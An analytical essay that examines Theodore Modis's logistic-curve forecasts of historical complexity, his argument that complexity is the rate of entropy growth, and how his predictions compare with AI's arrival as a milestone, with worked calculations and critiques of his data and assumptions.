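# Theodore Modis on entropy, complexity and the technological singularity

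## How Modis measures complexity from historical milestones

Theodore Modis is a Greek-born physicist who worked at CERN before he turned to business forecasting and founded the consultancy Growth Dynamics in Switzerland. He specialises in fitting S-shaped growth curves to subjects such as oil production, epidemics and product sales. In 2002 he applied the same curves to all of history and concluded that the pace of important change had just peaked, which made him one of the more persistent critics of the idea of a technological singularity.

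A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technology changes so fast that people can no longer predict or control human affairs. There are two main arguments for it here. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one. He called this an intelligence explosion. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolates the exponential growth of computing and other technologies to predict a singularity in 2045. Modis attacks Kurzweil's argument, which, unlike Good's, depends on a historical trend continuing. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer can hardly see past, and he does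 not mean a literal infinity.

### The logistic function

Modis holds that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, puts the law he prefers in words: the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly when there are few of them, and slowly again when the field is nearly full. The curve that obeys this law is the logistic function, or S-curve:

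f(x) = M / (1 + e^(−a(x − x₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and x₀ is the midpoint, also called the inflection point, where the curve rises fastest. The rate of growth is the derivative of this function, which Modis calls the logistic life cycle:

f′(x) = M·a / [(1 + e^(−a(x − x₀))) · (1 + e^(a(x − x₀)))]

The life cycle is a symmetrical bell curve that peaks at x₀ with a height of M·a/4. Far to the left of x₀, both formulas reduce to a simple exponential, so early data cannot be used to distinguish an S-curve from exponential growth. According to Modis, the matching exponential is only 15% above the S-curve when growth has reached 13% of its ceiling.

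### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

Fitting such a curve to history requires a number for how much changed and when, but no agreed measure of complexity exists. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis 2002, in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*) therefore works from dates alone. Modis first used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he gathered lists that other people had drawn up, which with his own made thirteen. They include Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, with 47 events from the Big Bang onward, timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, a table from a 1991 symposium on the history of life, and a list that the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer sent him.

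Together the lists hold 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time bins that widen toward the past, choosing the widths so that each bin contained one cluster. He treated each cluster as a single "canonical" milestone, a group of events of the highest importance. He used the cluster's peak as the milestone's date and the spread of dates around the peak as its error. The 28 canonical milestones range from the Big Bang to a cluster at 1995 that contains the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

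Next comes the step on which everything else rests. Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds, multiplied by the time until the next milestone:

importance = complexity added × duration

Modis then treats all canonical milestones as equally important, so the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap before the next. The cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor is dated 50 years before 2000, and the Internet cluster 5 years before 2000. The gap is 45 years, so the earlier cluster adds 1/45, or 0.022, in arbitrary units. The Renaissance cluster precedes the Industrial Revolution by 316 years, which gives 0.003. On this measure, the mid-twentieth-century cluster added about seven times as much complexity as the Renaissance. The latest milestone gets no value until the next one arrives, so 28 milestones yield 27 data points. Modis did not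 tie complexity to the growth of entropy until 2022.

Modis plots these values against each milestone's place in the sequence, from 1 to 28, rather than its date. Plotted by date, the curve would stay flat for billions of years and then rise steeply at the very end, and no logistic or exponential function of time could fit it. Numbering the milestones spaces out the recent ones. It also changes what "exponential" means, because each step along the axis covers a shorter period than the one before.

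### The two fits of 2002

On a logarithmic scale the 27 points lie roughly on a straight line, so either an exponential or the rising half of a logistic life cycle could fit them. Modis fitted both and compared them by chi-square, the sum of the squared differences between the data and the curve, with each difference first divided by its error. If a curve describes the data well, chi-square is close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of data points minus the number of adjustable constants. Chi-square was 20.2 for the logistic, with 24 degrees of freedom, and 28.3 for the exponential, with 25. The centre of the fitted logistic is at milestone 27.89, or about 1990.

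Modis reported these results as confidence levels of 70% and 30%. Each figure is the probability of a chi-square at least as large as the one observed if the curve being tested were the true one. The two figures add up to 100% by coincidence and are not the odds on the two curves. The logistic fits somewhat better, but the data do not exclude either curve.

Putting the fitted constants back into the formulas shows where the two part company.

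| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Actual gap to the next (years) | Gap on the logistic fit | Gap on the exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24. Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 210 | 276 |
| 25. Industrial Revolution | 223 | 123 | 108 | 130 |
| 26. Modern physics, electricity, automobile | 100 | 50 | 62 | 61 |
| 27. Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 50 | 45 | 42 | 29 |
| 28. Internet, human genome | 5 | unknown in 2002 | 38 | 13 |

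The exponential fits the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution more closely. It fits poorly at milestone 27, where it predicts that the gap shrinks to 29 years, but the gap stayed at 45. Modis acknowledges in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022) that the two fits describe the data about equally well except at this most recent point.

It is also one of the least secure points. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's reaches into the twentieth century, and Modis thought its calendar format too coarse there, so he drew up his own list partly to fill that gap. Clusters with a single entry, including those of the last hundred years, had no spread from which to compute an error, so he arbitrarily assigned them the average error. He also warned that chi-square leaves out two sources of uncertainty, the disagreements over when events happened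 and the assumption of equal importance. Four years later, in *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) wrote more bluntly that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

Modis had one outside check on his result, a separate list of 13 critical transitions in evolution that Richard Coren had published and a reviewer brought to his attention. A logistic fit to Coren's dates put the midpoint around 1860. Modis called this exceptionally good agreement for so coarse a list, but he also called it fortuitous. The date is 130 years from Modis's own midpoint, a negligible gap on the scale of the universe but a large one for anyone trying to tell whether the peak has passed.

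### Why the exponential runs out of time

Modis had a second reason for preferring the logistic, and it comes from the arithmetic of the exponential fit. The fitted steepness is 0.7554 per milestone, and e^0.7554 is 2.13, so each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before and each gap is 2.13 times shorter. After the Internet the gaps run 13.4 years, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4, 0.7 and so on. There is no last milestone in this series, yet the gaps add up to a finite total:

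13.4 / (1 − 1/2.13) ≈ 25 years

If the count starts from 1995, infinitely many milestones accumulate at about 2020. Modis counted from 2000 in his original article and so put this point just before 2026. He later recalculated the dates from 1995 and put "infinite change" within a year of 2022.

The "exponential" in the milestone chart is therefore hyperbolic growth in calendar time, because the complexity of each milestone is inversely proportional to the time left before the milestones pile up. Andrey Korotayev starts from this observation in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, which re-analyzes the same kind of series.

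Modis argued that the pile-up would mean people born in the mid-1940s live to see all the change that can ever take place, which he considered absurd, so the logistic must be right. This argument works against an exponential that continues forever, but not against one that continues for a few more milestones and then bends. Modis himself proposed such a curve in 2006. From the histories of world population, American oil and transistor counts, he estimated that a process that has begun to look explosive has less than a hundredfold growth left. Applying this to the milestones put the midpoint at number 32, four milestones later than in his fit. Modis considered the two estimates to be in good agreement, given how crude the methods were.

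Kurzweil instead used Modis's lists in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as evidence that the acceleration was heading for a singularity. In his review, Modis complained that all the data in that chapter's graphs came from two of his articles, and that Kurzweil had counted the average of the lists as another list and then claimed 15 independent sources. The first complaint seems too strong, because Kurzweil's website for the book credits separate geological and fossil studies for at least one of the charts, *Countdown to Singularity*. The complaint about independence is fair, and Modis made the same criticism of his own data. He had supplied the dates for Boyer's list, his own list consisted of guesses, the other twelve lists had influenced both, and one source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

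### Objections to the milestones

Because any list of milestones reflects its compiler's choices, Modis pools thirteen lists, most of them drawn up for other purposes, and takes his milestones from the clusters of events. Pooling reduces the effect of individual quirks but does less to resolve dates on which specialists disagree. Across the lists, for example, dates for human control of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. For a later version of the study, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. He credits four scientists, two of them laureates, with specific additions, but they had already seen his list and each suggested only one or two further events, so their contributions are closer to an endorsement than to an independent sample.

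A related objection is that the Big Bang and the Internet do not belong in one series. Modis replies that this hardly matters, because everything up to the fall of Rome follows a pure exponential with tiny values, so dropping the cosmic and biological milestones would barely change the fit. He is probably right, but then 15 billion years of data provide very little evidence for the peak, and the case for it depends on a handful of gaps between milestones since the Renaissance.

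The assumption of equal importance is harder to defend. Modis originally argued that if one keeps only the most important milestones, their average importance is high and the spread around it relatively small. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still calls the assumption defensible, arguing that each milestone was transformative enough to reshape later human development, but describes the method as approximate and heuristic. Even a modest inequality would matter. If the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor were 1.6 times as important as the average milestone, its complexity would rise from 0.022 to 0.035 and land on the exponential curve. A reasonable historian might easily allow a factor of 1.6, since the cluster also contains the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, and by a rule in the 2002 article a milestone's importance is the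 sum of the importance of the events that share its date. The data can't show whether the milestones are equally important, because Modis's only measure of importance is a formula that already assumes it is constant.

Modis himself raised the most damaging objection, which is that people remember recent events better than remote ones, and fewer of the remote ones stand out. This alone, he wrote in 2012, "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was just as important as the Internet, and Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook was. If a list-maker records events more sparsely in proportion to their age, the gaps between them will shrink by a constant factor and the events will cluster near the moment of writing, in whatever century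 the list-maker lives. Kevin Kelly similarly concluded in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the essay to which Kurzweil was replying in 2006, that a singularity will always appear to be just about to happen.

Modis answered his own objection in 2025. He argued that the importance of a handful of top-ranking events should survive the passage of time, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten an event of that rank. He also thought recent milestones were unlikely to have gone unrecognised, since people saw the importance of the Internet at once and that of nuclear energy in advance. These arguments address only events missing from the list. Contemporaries can still rank a recent event too high, as in the Facebook example, and instant recognition does not prevent that. The objection would undermine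 Kurzweil's forecast as well as Modis's, because if the acceleration is an effect of memory, there is neither an exponential trend leading to a singularity nor a bell curve peaking in the 1990s.

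## Complexity as the rate at which entropy grows

The milestones alone cannot decide between a bell curve and an exponential, so the case for a peak needs some other reason to expect one. Modis offered a reason from thermodynamics in his 2022 article. The argument has five steps:

1. The entropy of a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, never falls. This is the second law of thermodynamics.
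2. Entropy grows almost exponentially at first and later creeps toward a maximum, so it follows some kind of S-curve.
3. Complexity is a system's capacity to take in information at a given time, and entropy is the information it has accumulated. Complexity is therefore the rate at which entropy grows: C = dS/dt.
4. The slope of an S-curve is a bell curve, so complexity rises, peaks at entropy's inflection point and falls.
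5. The human world follows the same pattern, and the milestones put it near the peak.

Physicists define entropy in several related ways. Ludwig Boltzmann's version counts the microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, and takes the logarithm. Claude Shannon's version, from information theory, applies to any set of outcomes with probabilities p:

S = −Σ p log₂ p

Modis takes entropy to be information content in Shannon's sense, which is the average number of bits needed to report which outcome occurred. He illustrates this with a living room. Someone who hears that the room is tidy can guess where most things are. If it is a mess, the television may be upside down and the pillows on the floor, so a full description takes longer.

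Modis gives two definitions of complexity and treats them as one. The first is a system's capacity to take in information, and the second is how hard the system is to describe. But a library that has stopped buying books takes in nothing new and is still hard to describe. The formula dS/dt measures the buying, so it fits only the first definition. Modis uses examples to address whether the two definitions go together in real systems.

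### Cream in coffee

Cream floating on coffee has low entropy and a fully mixed cup has high entropy, but both are easy to describe. A description takes many words only in between, when tendrils of cream wind through the coffee. Modis takes his numbers from *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014), which simulates the cup as an n by n grid of cells with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In one version, each step swaps a neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. In the other, the cream particles wander independently and any number can share a cell.

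They estimated entropy by compressing an image of the whole grid with the program gzip and measuring the file's size. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the image, averaging each cell with its neighbours and sorting the averages into mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. Then they compressed the blurred image and called the size of that file the "apparent complexity". Blurring removes random speckle, so a fully mixed cup gives a small file.

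In both versions, entropy kept rising while complexity rose and then fell. The three researchers suspected that some of the rise in complexity was spurious, because tiny fluctuations can flip a cell back and forth when its average lies near the border between two shades. When they used seven shades and a correction that evened out each row, the hump in complexity flattened in the independent version but remained in the swapping version. They also proved that the independent version never becomes complex. Anyone who knows the grid size n and the elapsed time t can calculate the blurred image, so its description needs only about log₂ n + log₂ t bits.

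A few days after they posted the paper, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious error in the experiment. Aaronson explained in a June 2014 correction to his blog post of the same title that the swapping version never becomes complex either, which follows from a 2009 result in probability theory. The remaining hump was probably also due to the border effect. Aaronson stood by the general idea that complexity rises and falls, and by the method of measuring it, but called the automaton a bad example. In 2025 Carroll said on his podcast *Mindscape* that the three were still working on the paper.

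Aaronson had been explaining the error in public since 2014. Modis nevertheless wrote in 2022 that the study had found a symmetric bell curve, and counted it as a quantitative demonstration of his thesis. In 2025 he remarked that the work was still unpublished "for some reason".

Even the original results would not have established C = dS/dt, which requires entropy to follow an S-curve that is steepest when complexity peaks. Aaronson and colleagues report that entropy in the independent version jumps at the first step, and they describe no S-curve. Modis notes only that entropy approached a ceiling. Diffusion theory also predicts no S-curve. The mixed layer between cream and coffee widens in proportion to √t, and the entropy of mixing grows with its width, so the growth rate falls as 1/√t from the start.

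The rate of entropy growth also scales differently from the measured complexity. In the simulations, the maximum entropy and the time needed to reach the complexity peak both grew as n². So dS/dt, an amount of entropy divided by a time, should be about the same in a large cup as in a small one, but the measured complexity peak grew in proportion to n.

A stirred cup of coffee could behave as Modis describes, although the simulation did not include stirring. Stirring folds the cream into thin sheets and lengthens its boundary with the coffee, so mixing can speed up before it slows down. Carroll also thinks that coffee left unstirred may never look very complex.

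When a reader of his blog proposed a measure based on available energy, Aaronson gave a more general reason not to equate complexity with the rate of entropy growth. He expected the independent version to use up free energy, the energy available to do work, at a rate that rises and then falls, even though no interesting structure ever forms in it. The diffusion argument implies that the rate falls from the start, but either way it changes greatly while apparent complexity stays low.

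### A die worn into a sphere

In *The relationship between entropy and complexity quantitatively*, Modis (2024) later turned to a system simple enough to calculate, a fair die thrown so many times that its corners wear away. He reports that entropy follows an S-curve, while complexity rises, peaks and falls toward zero as the die approaches a sphere. In his 2026 article, Modis writes that as the die first wears, it can come to rest on a rounded corner, a seventh possible outcome that makes the throws harder to predict. Once the die is a perfect sphere, it lands the same way every time, and Modis calls this a state of maximum entropy and minimal complexity.

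Shannon's formula gives a different result for the final state. A fair die yields log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits per throw. Seven equally likely outcomes would yield 2.81 bits, and a single certain outcome yields 0. Shannon's entropy per throw therefore rises slightly and then falls to zero, as complexity does in Modis's account.

"Maximum entropy" could still be right if entropy means the total information from all the throws so far. Each throw of a new die adds 2.58 bits to that total and each throw of a sphere adds nothing, so the total climbs and levels off. C = dS/dt then holds exactly, because entropy is defined as the sum of the complexities. But the second law doesn't explain why the total never falls, since no running total of non-negative numbers can fall. The total would also lack a logistic function's slow start, since it would grow at 92% or more of its top rate from the first throw.

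If one instead counted each point on which a sphere can come to rest as a separate outcome, the sphere's entropy would be very high, but it would no longer land the same way every time.

Modis says the relation follows from his definitions, and he is right on the running-total reading. But a relation that is true by definition cannot show when a real system's complexity will peak. To show that, he needs evidence that the system's entropy follows an S-curve.

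### Systems that settle without an S-curve

Many systems change fastest at the beginning, when they are furthest from balance. The simplest formula for this kind of settling, or relaxation, is

S = S_max (1 − e^(−kt))

where k sets the speed. The slope is k·S_max·e^(−kt), which is largest at t = 0 and falls from then on. If complexity were dS/dt, such a system would be most complex at the very first moment, when Modis expects it to be simple. The second law requires only that entropy not fall, and this curve obeys it as well as an S-curve does.

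Complexity can still rise and fall in such a system if one measures it another way. Shiner, Davison and Landsberg (2000), in *Response to Comments on “Simple Measure for Complexity”*, defend a measure built from disorder, Δ = S/S_max, and order, 1 − Δ. In its simplest form complexity is the product of the two:

complexity = Δ(1 − Δ)

The product Δ(1 − Δ) is zero at both extremes and largest when entropy is at half its maximum. If entropy follows a logistic function with steepness a, then dS/dt = a·S_max·Δ(1 − Δ), and Modis's complexity is the same as theirs apart from a constant. This connects his formula to a respected measure in the physics literature, but only if one already assumes the S-curve. In the relaxation above, by contrast, Δ(1 − Δ) peaks at t = ln 2/k, when entropy is growing at half its initial rate.

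So complexity can peak at an intermediate level of entropy without being the rate at which entropy grows. That level also doesn't by itself tell us when the peak occurs. *Statistical Complexity and Fisher-Shannon Information. Applications* (2012) plots the complexity of a simplified gas against its entropy instead of against time. Converting the entropy axis to time requires stretching or shrinking it according to how fast entropy grew, and the relation between entropy and time is generally not simple.

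Nor does a given level of entropy fix the level of complexity. Li (1991), in *On the Relationship between Complexity and Entropy for Markov Chains*, worked this out for long sequences of symbols. He cut the sequences into blocks of N symbols and calculated the entropy H of the blocks. For large N in the sequences he studied,

H(N) ≈ C + hN

Here h is the sequence's entropy per symbol, a measure of its randomness, and C is the information that the sequence's past gives about its future, which Li uses as the measure of complexity. Tosses of a fair coin have h = 1 and C = 0. The alternating sequence 010101… has h = 0 and C = 1, while an endless row of zeros has h = 0 and C = 0. Longer repeating patterns also have h = 0, but can make C arbitrarily large. Since h is the slope of a straight line and C is its intercept, the two are independent, so one entropy value allows many complexity values,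 and vice versa.

Modis lists Li among the researchers who had suggested that complexity first rises and then falls with entropy. But Li reports this as other people's speculation and concludes that there is no universal relationship between the two. His result does not refute C = dS/dt outright, because two systems with the same entropy can be changing at different speeds. But it removes the general law that Modis would need to apply the pattern he sees in coffee to civilisation.

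Modis acknowledges that the relationship is not always one-to-one, but argues that his formula could still hold more widely because the definitions of entropy are related, as are most definitions of complexity. Aaronson and colleagues do find links among four measures of complexity, including sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that captures the non-random part of an object. But they show that sophistication never becomes large for their coffee cup, since a short description of the simulation already covers nearly everything it could produce. Related measures can therefore differ in whether they peak.

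### Complexity at equilibrium

A system in equilibrium has constant entropy, so dS/dt is zero and the formula gives it zero complexity, regardless of its structure. Modis conceded in 2025 that this "would be wrong". He now holds that the relation is exact only for his own definitions and gives qualitative insight elsewhere. In 2026 he replaced the equals sign with an "approximately equal" sign. He says a system in equilibrium has very small but nonzero complexity.

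The Ising model, a standard model in physics, seems to be complex even when its entropy is constant. It is a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours, while heat disturbs them. Nearly all of them point the same way when the grid is cold, and they point at random when it is hot. At one critical temperature between these, the grid breaks up into patches of every size. A reader raised this case on Aaronson's blog, and Aaronson judged from a picture that the apparent complexity was almost certainly large. Carroll, commenting on the same page, called it "a very good example". Modis's formula gives zero if the temperature stays at the critical value, because the entropy does not change.

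James Crutchfield, David Feldman and Cosma Shalizi had raised the same objection against Shiner and colleagues, arguing that a measure that is zero at equilibrium could not distinguish a cold Ising model from a hot or a critical one. Shiner and colleagues answered that S_max need not be the equilibrium entropy, and that with another reference point the complexity is not zero at equilibrium. Modis cannot give that answer, because dS/dt is zero at equilibrium whichever maximum he chooses.

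### The Universe and the solar system

The Universe began as a smooth, hot plasma and will probably end in heat death, with its particles thinly and evenly spread. Both states are easy to describe, unlike the galaxies and planets in between. Aaronson and colleagues use the same illustration. Modis goes further and places the peak of complexity midway through entropy's rise, which he identifies with his last two milestones, both in the twentieth century.

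Published estimates of the Universe's entropy do not support that date. *Entropy Production and the Maximum Entropy of the Universe* (Patel and Lineweaver, 2019), which Modis cites for the slow approach to heat death, puts the present entropy of the observable Universe at about 10¹⁰⁴ in units of Boltzmann's constant, most of it in supermassive black holes. The Universe is about 10¹⁰ years old, and heat death is about 10¹⁰⁰ years away. Carroll gives 10¹⁰³ for the present entropy and about 10¹²² for the final entropy. By his figures, the Universe has reached one part in 10¹⁹ of its final entropy, whereas a logistic function at its midpoint has reached half of its final value.

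The comparison depends on whether one counts the entropy of the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never affect us. Patel and Lineweaver's second estimate includes it, which raises the present figure to about 10¹²², the same order of magnitude as Carroll's final value. These figures are too rough to locate a midpoint. There is also no consensus on the maximum.

These estimates also show little sign of a smooth S-curve. According to Carroll, entropy rose from perhaps 10¹⁰ in the first instants to 10⁸⁸ once the Universe had filled with particles, and to 10¹⁰³ as black holes formed. Patel and Lineweaver argue that the growth rate depends on which processes are possible at a given time and how fast they can run. For example, matter could not collapse under gravity until the initial burst of expansion had ended, and today's accelerating expansion is stopping the growth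 of the largest structures.

Modis also cites the remark in Carroll's 2016 book *The Big Picture* that "complexity is about to begin declining". For the Universe as a whole, "about to" can cover billions of years. In 2025 Carroll said that he could not tell how close the peak was, since it depends on the scale considered and on how much life and technology there is elsewhere. Star formation peaked about four billion years after the Big Bang, so by that indicator complexity may have peaked long ago. But Carroll described the biosphere as "nowhere near" saturation and human civilisation as only beginning its technological development. Modis concludes nearly the opposite about the human world.

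The solar system has a clearer lifetime. Modis says it is 4.6 billion years old and the Sun has enough hydrogen for another 5 billion years, and he infers that complexity peaks roughly halfway through, "not far from our times". The midpoint of that 9.6-billion-year lifetime is 200 million years from now. But the Sun has been brightening slowly since it formed and will continue to do so, so there is no reason to expect the solar system to produce entropy fastest at the midpoint.

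### The Earth as an open system

The second law applies to closed systems, and the Earth is not one. Carroll explains that for each photon of visible light the Earth receives from the Sun, it sends about 20 infrared photons back into space, with roughly 20 times the entropy. Plants, animals and cities can therefore become more ordered while total entropy rises. With some five billion years of sunlight left, the second law does not require complexity on Earth to fall in the coming decades.

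Modis agrees that the human world is an open system. His reply draws on the physicist W. T. Grandy, who argued in 2004 that the time derivative of entropy (dS/dt), not entropy itself, governs large-scale processes away from equilibrium. Even if he is right, dS/dt does not necessarily measure complexity. An open system with a steady supply of energy can also produce entropy at a steady rate for as long as the supply lasts. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson instead measures complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. This ranks human society above brains, brains above plants and plants above stars. Chaisson's measure has no built-in peak and can keep rising as more energy flows through the same mass.

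Modis uses choice as an analogy for complexity in the human world. A person with one option has a simple life, but having 20 or 30 options that each need attention makes it complicated. With millions of options, he suggests, people would choose at random and life would become simpler again. That may well be true of some decisions, but it does not show how many options are too many for a society, or that ours is close to that number.

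Modis adds up the complexity values of his milestones and calls the total "akin (if not equal)" to entropy. But by his own formula, each value is the *increase* in complexity that a milestone brings, so the total is complexity itself, which levels off but never falls. Complexity declines in his account only because he uses the word "complexity" for the increases and "entropy" for their total.

The addition also departs from C = dS/dt. Under that equation, entropy is the sum of each complexity value multiplied by the number of years it lasted. Each value is 1 divided by the gap, so every product is 1, as in 1/316 × 316 for the Renaissance cluster. Entropy would then rise by the same amount at every milestone, and its rate of growth would be the number of milestones per year. That rate peaks when the gaps are shortest, so the milestone dates are still the only evidence for a peak.

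## The forecasts, the missing milestones and the arrival of AI

In the 2022 article, Modis reuses his old logistic curve instead of fitting a new one to those dates. He draws it through the running total of the 2002 complexity values, which he uses as a stand-in for entropy. At the latest milestone the curve is at about half its ceiling, where its slope is steepest. That slope represents complexity, so complexity is at its maximum and has to fall. Since complexity is one divided by the gap between milestones, the gaps must then grow longer. A singularity needs the gaps to keep shrinking toward zero, so he concludes that none is coming.

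Modis gets dates by running the formula backwards. The logistic gives the Internet cluster, milestone 28, a complexity of 0.0265. One divided by 0.0265 is about 38, so the next milestone should come 38 years after the Internet's date of 1995, in 2033. Milestone 29 has a complexity of 0.0223, which puts milestone 30 another 45 years later, in 2078. In 2002, counting from 2000, he had forecast these two milestones for 2038 and 2083.

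| Milestone | Date on the logistic fit | Date on the exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The method gives dates for future milestones but does not identify them. For 2033 Modis suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, and for 2078 teleportation or the creation of life. He also recalled that Paul Boyer's list had ended with two undated future events, in which humans first devastate other species and the environment and then disappear. He thought some scientists would find those events more likely than a singularity.

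### The five missing milestones

Under the exponential fit, five new milestones should have appeared by 2022, but Modis saw none. There had been many small ones, he wrote, "but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy". He had made the same argument in 2012, when he could find no candidate for the milestone due in 2009, and in a 2020 update, when he counted three missing. He gave these forecasts more weight than the logistic's slightly better fit or the position of the last data point, both of which he called "weak arguments" in 2012.

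The missing milestones count against Modis's own exponential. He attributes its rate of growth to supporters of the singularity, yet Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045. Modis acknowledged in 2012 that his exponential brought the singularity forward by 20 years or so. He added that the uncertainty "could easily be more than 20 years", given how crude the method was. An error of that size would account for most of the difference between the two dates.

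A short calculation, which is not in Modis's articles, shows how much depends on the end date. Suppose each gap is still 2.13 times shorter than the last, as in his fit, but the milestones pile up in 2045. The gaps after 1995 then have to add up to 50 years, so the first one lasts

50 × (1 − 1/2.13) ≈ 27 years

and the next milestone falls in about 2022. On this curve, none of the five milestones would have been missing when Modis wrote. It is a poor description of earlier history, since it makes the gaps after the Industrial Revolution and after the modern-physics cluster more than twice as long as they were. But the missing milestones alone do not rule out 2045.

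The missing milestones also add less to the 2002 data than they seem to. The exponential curve already fitted the last data point poorly, and for the next milestone to arrive in 2009, the gap between milestones would have had to shrink from 45 years to 13 in one step. Its failure to do so is evidence against such a steep curve, but it doesn't show that gaps are getting longer, because a steady gap of 45 years, or one that shrinks slowly, would also have produced no milestone by 2021.

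### AI becomes the fourteenth milestone

The wait for a new milestone ended soon afterwards, when Modis (2023) counted AI as the latest one in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*. He developed the analysis in a 2025 article in the journal *Complexity*, where he dropped the cosmic and biological milestones and kept 14 human ones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. The Internet cluster, formerly number 28, became number 13.

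The 14 milestones come from 128 entries. Modis reused Carl Sagan's calendar, Boyer's list, and a list he had drawn up with Eric Schwartz, a professor at Boston University. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited, and the few suggestions from scientists. Sagan and Boyer compiled their lists long before 2023, so they provide no support for counting AI as a milestone. Modis says he considers AI comparable in importance to the Internet, the transistor and the printing press.

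The date of 2023 is also a matter of judgement. Modis dates a milestone to when society began to feel its impact, and he usually averages the dates in a cluster. He labels this cluster "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", but social media was having an impact well before 2023, and in 2012 he was already discussing whether Facebook belonged on the list. If he had counted social media separately at around 2009, it would have supplied the exponential's first missing milestone. Averaging the dates of the cluster's three parts would have made its date earlier and the gap after the Internet shorter than 28 years.

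Modis fits a logistic life cycle to the 13 milestones whose gaps are known and reports an R² of 0.985, where 1 means the fitted values match the data perfectly. He also fits only the 56 entries for what he calls major milestones, events that appear at least twice in the data, and gets an R² of 0.980. The first fit predicts the next milestone in 2052 and the second in 2050. Modis suggests that this milestone could combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

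Unlike the 2002 article, this one does not compare the logistic with an exponential, and a high R² cannot replace that comparison. Modis made a similar point against Kurzweil in 2012, writing that a high correlation does not mean a curve represents the data well and that chi-square is a better criterion. As a check, an exponential that grows by a factor of 1.62 per milestone also reaches an R² of 0.98 on the same 13 values. This curve is far too high for the oldest milestones, but their values are so small that they barely affect R². It would put the next milestone at about 2040, a decade before Modis's date.

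The measured values show no decline, so the whole downward half of the bell curve is extrapolation. Each of the 13 gaps in the 2025 data is shorter than the one before, and from the Renaissance on they are 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. Modis's best evidence for a bend is that the gaps have been shrinking more slowly. The gap after the Industrial Revolution was 2.3 times as long as the next one, while the last two reductions were by factors of 1.25 and 1.6.

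Modis's printed forecasts for the full data set also do not match his printed constants, which are a steepness of 0.7907, a ceiling of 0.1945 and a midpoint at milestone 13.75. In his formula, these constants give AI a complexity of 0.0381, but his forecast table has 0.0350. They put the next two milestones in about 2049 and 2082, but the table has 2052 and 2092. The dates for the major milestones do match their own constants to within a year.

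A difference of a few years in the next milestone's date hardly affects the general forecast, but it determines whether AI adds more complexity than the Internet. The Internet's complexity is 1/28, or 0.0357, so AI adds more only if the next milestone arrives within 28 years, before 2051. In 2023 Modis forecast the milestone for 2052, which would make AI's contribution somewhat smaller than the Internet's, but in 2025 he moved it to 2050, which would make it slightly larger.

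### How the 2002 forecast did

If one accepts AI in 2023 as milestone 29, the old forecasts can be compared with an actual date. The following comparison is simple arithmetic on Modis's published numbers.

| | Gap after the Internet (years) | Complexity of the Internet cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic fit of 2002 | 38 | 0.0265 |
| Actual, with AI in 2023 | 28 | 0.0357 |
| Exponential fit of 2002 | 13 | 0.0744 |

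The logistic was 10 years too late and the exponential about 15 years too early, so the logistic did better. But its error is awkward for a theory about a peak. The highest complexity the 2002 curve can reach is its ceiling times its steepness, divided by four:

0.1375 × 0.7735 / 4 ≈ 0.0266

One divided by 0.0266 is again about 38 years, so the gap on this curve is never shorter than that. The Internet cluster was about a third above the supposed maximum. Modis could attribute this to the uncertainty of more than 20 years that he conceded in 2012, but the same uncertainty could also explain the exponential's error.

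In 2025 Modis wrote that AI had come ten years early and that the new results were largely compatible with those of 2002. The bell curve has a similar width, but its peak moved from about 1990 to 2015 or 2016, depending on the data set, which is roughly three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI. The ceiling, the total complexity that history will ever accumulate, rose by about 40%. In both studies the peak falls shortly before the latest milestone. This would also happen if growth were continuing and each new fitted curve bent just after the data ended.

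The 2025 curve's maximum corresponds to a gap of about 26 years between milestones, so this new prediction would also fail if another milestone of comparable importance arrived before 2049.

### Population, a flatter curve and a softer claim

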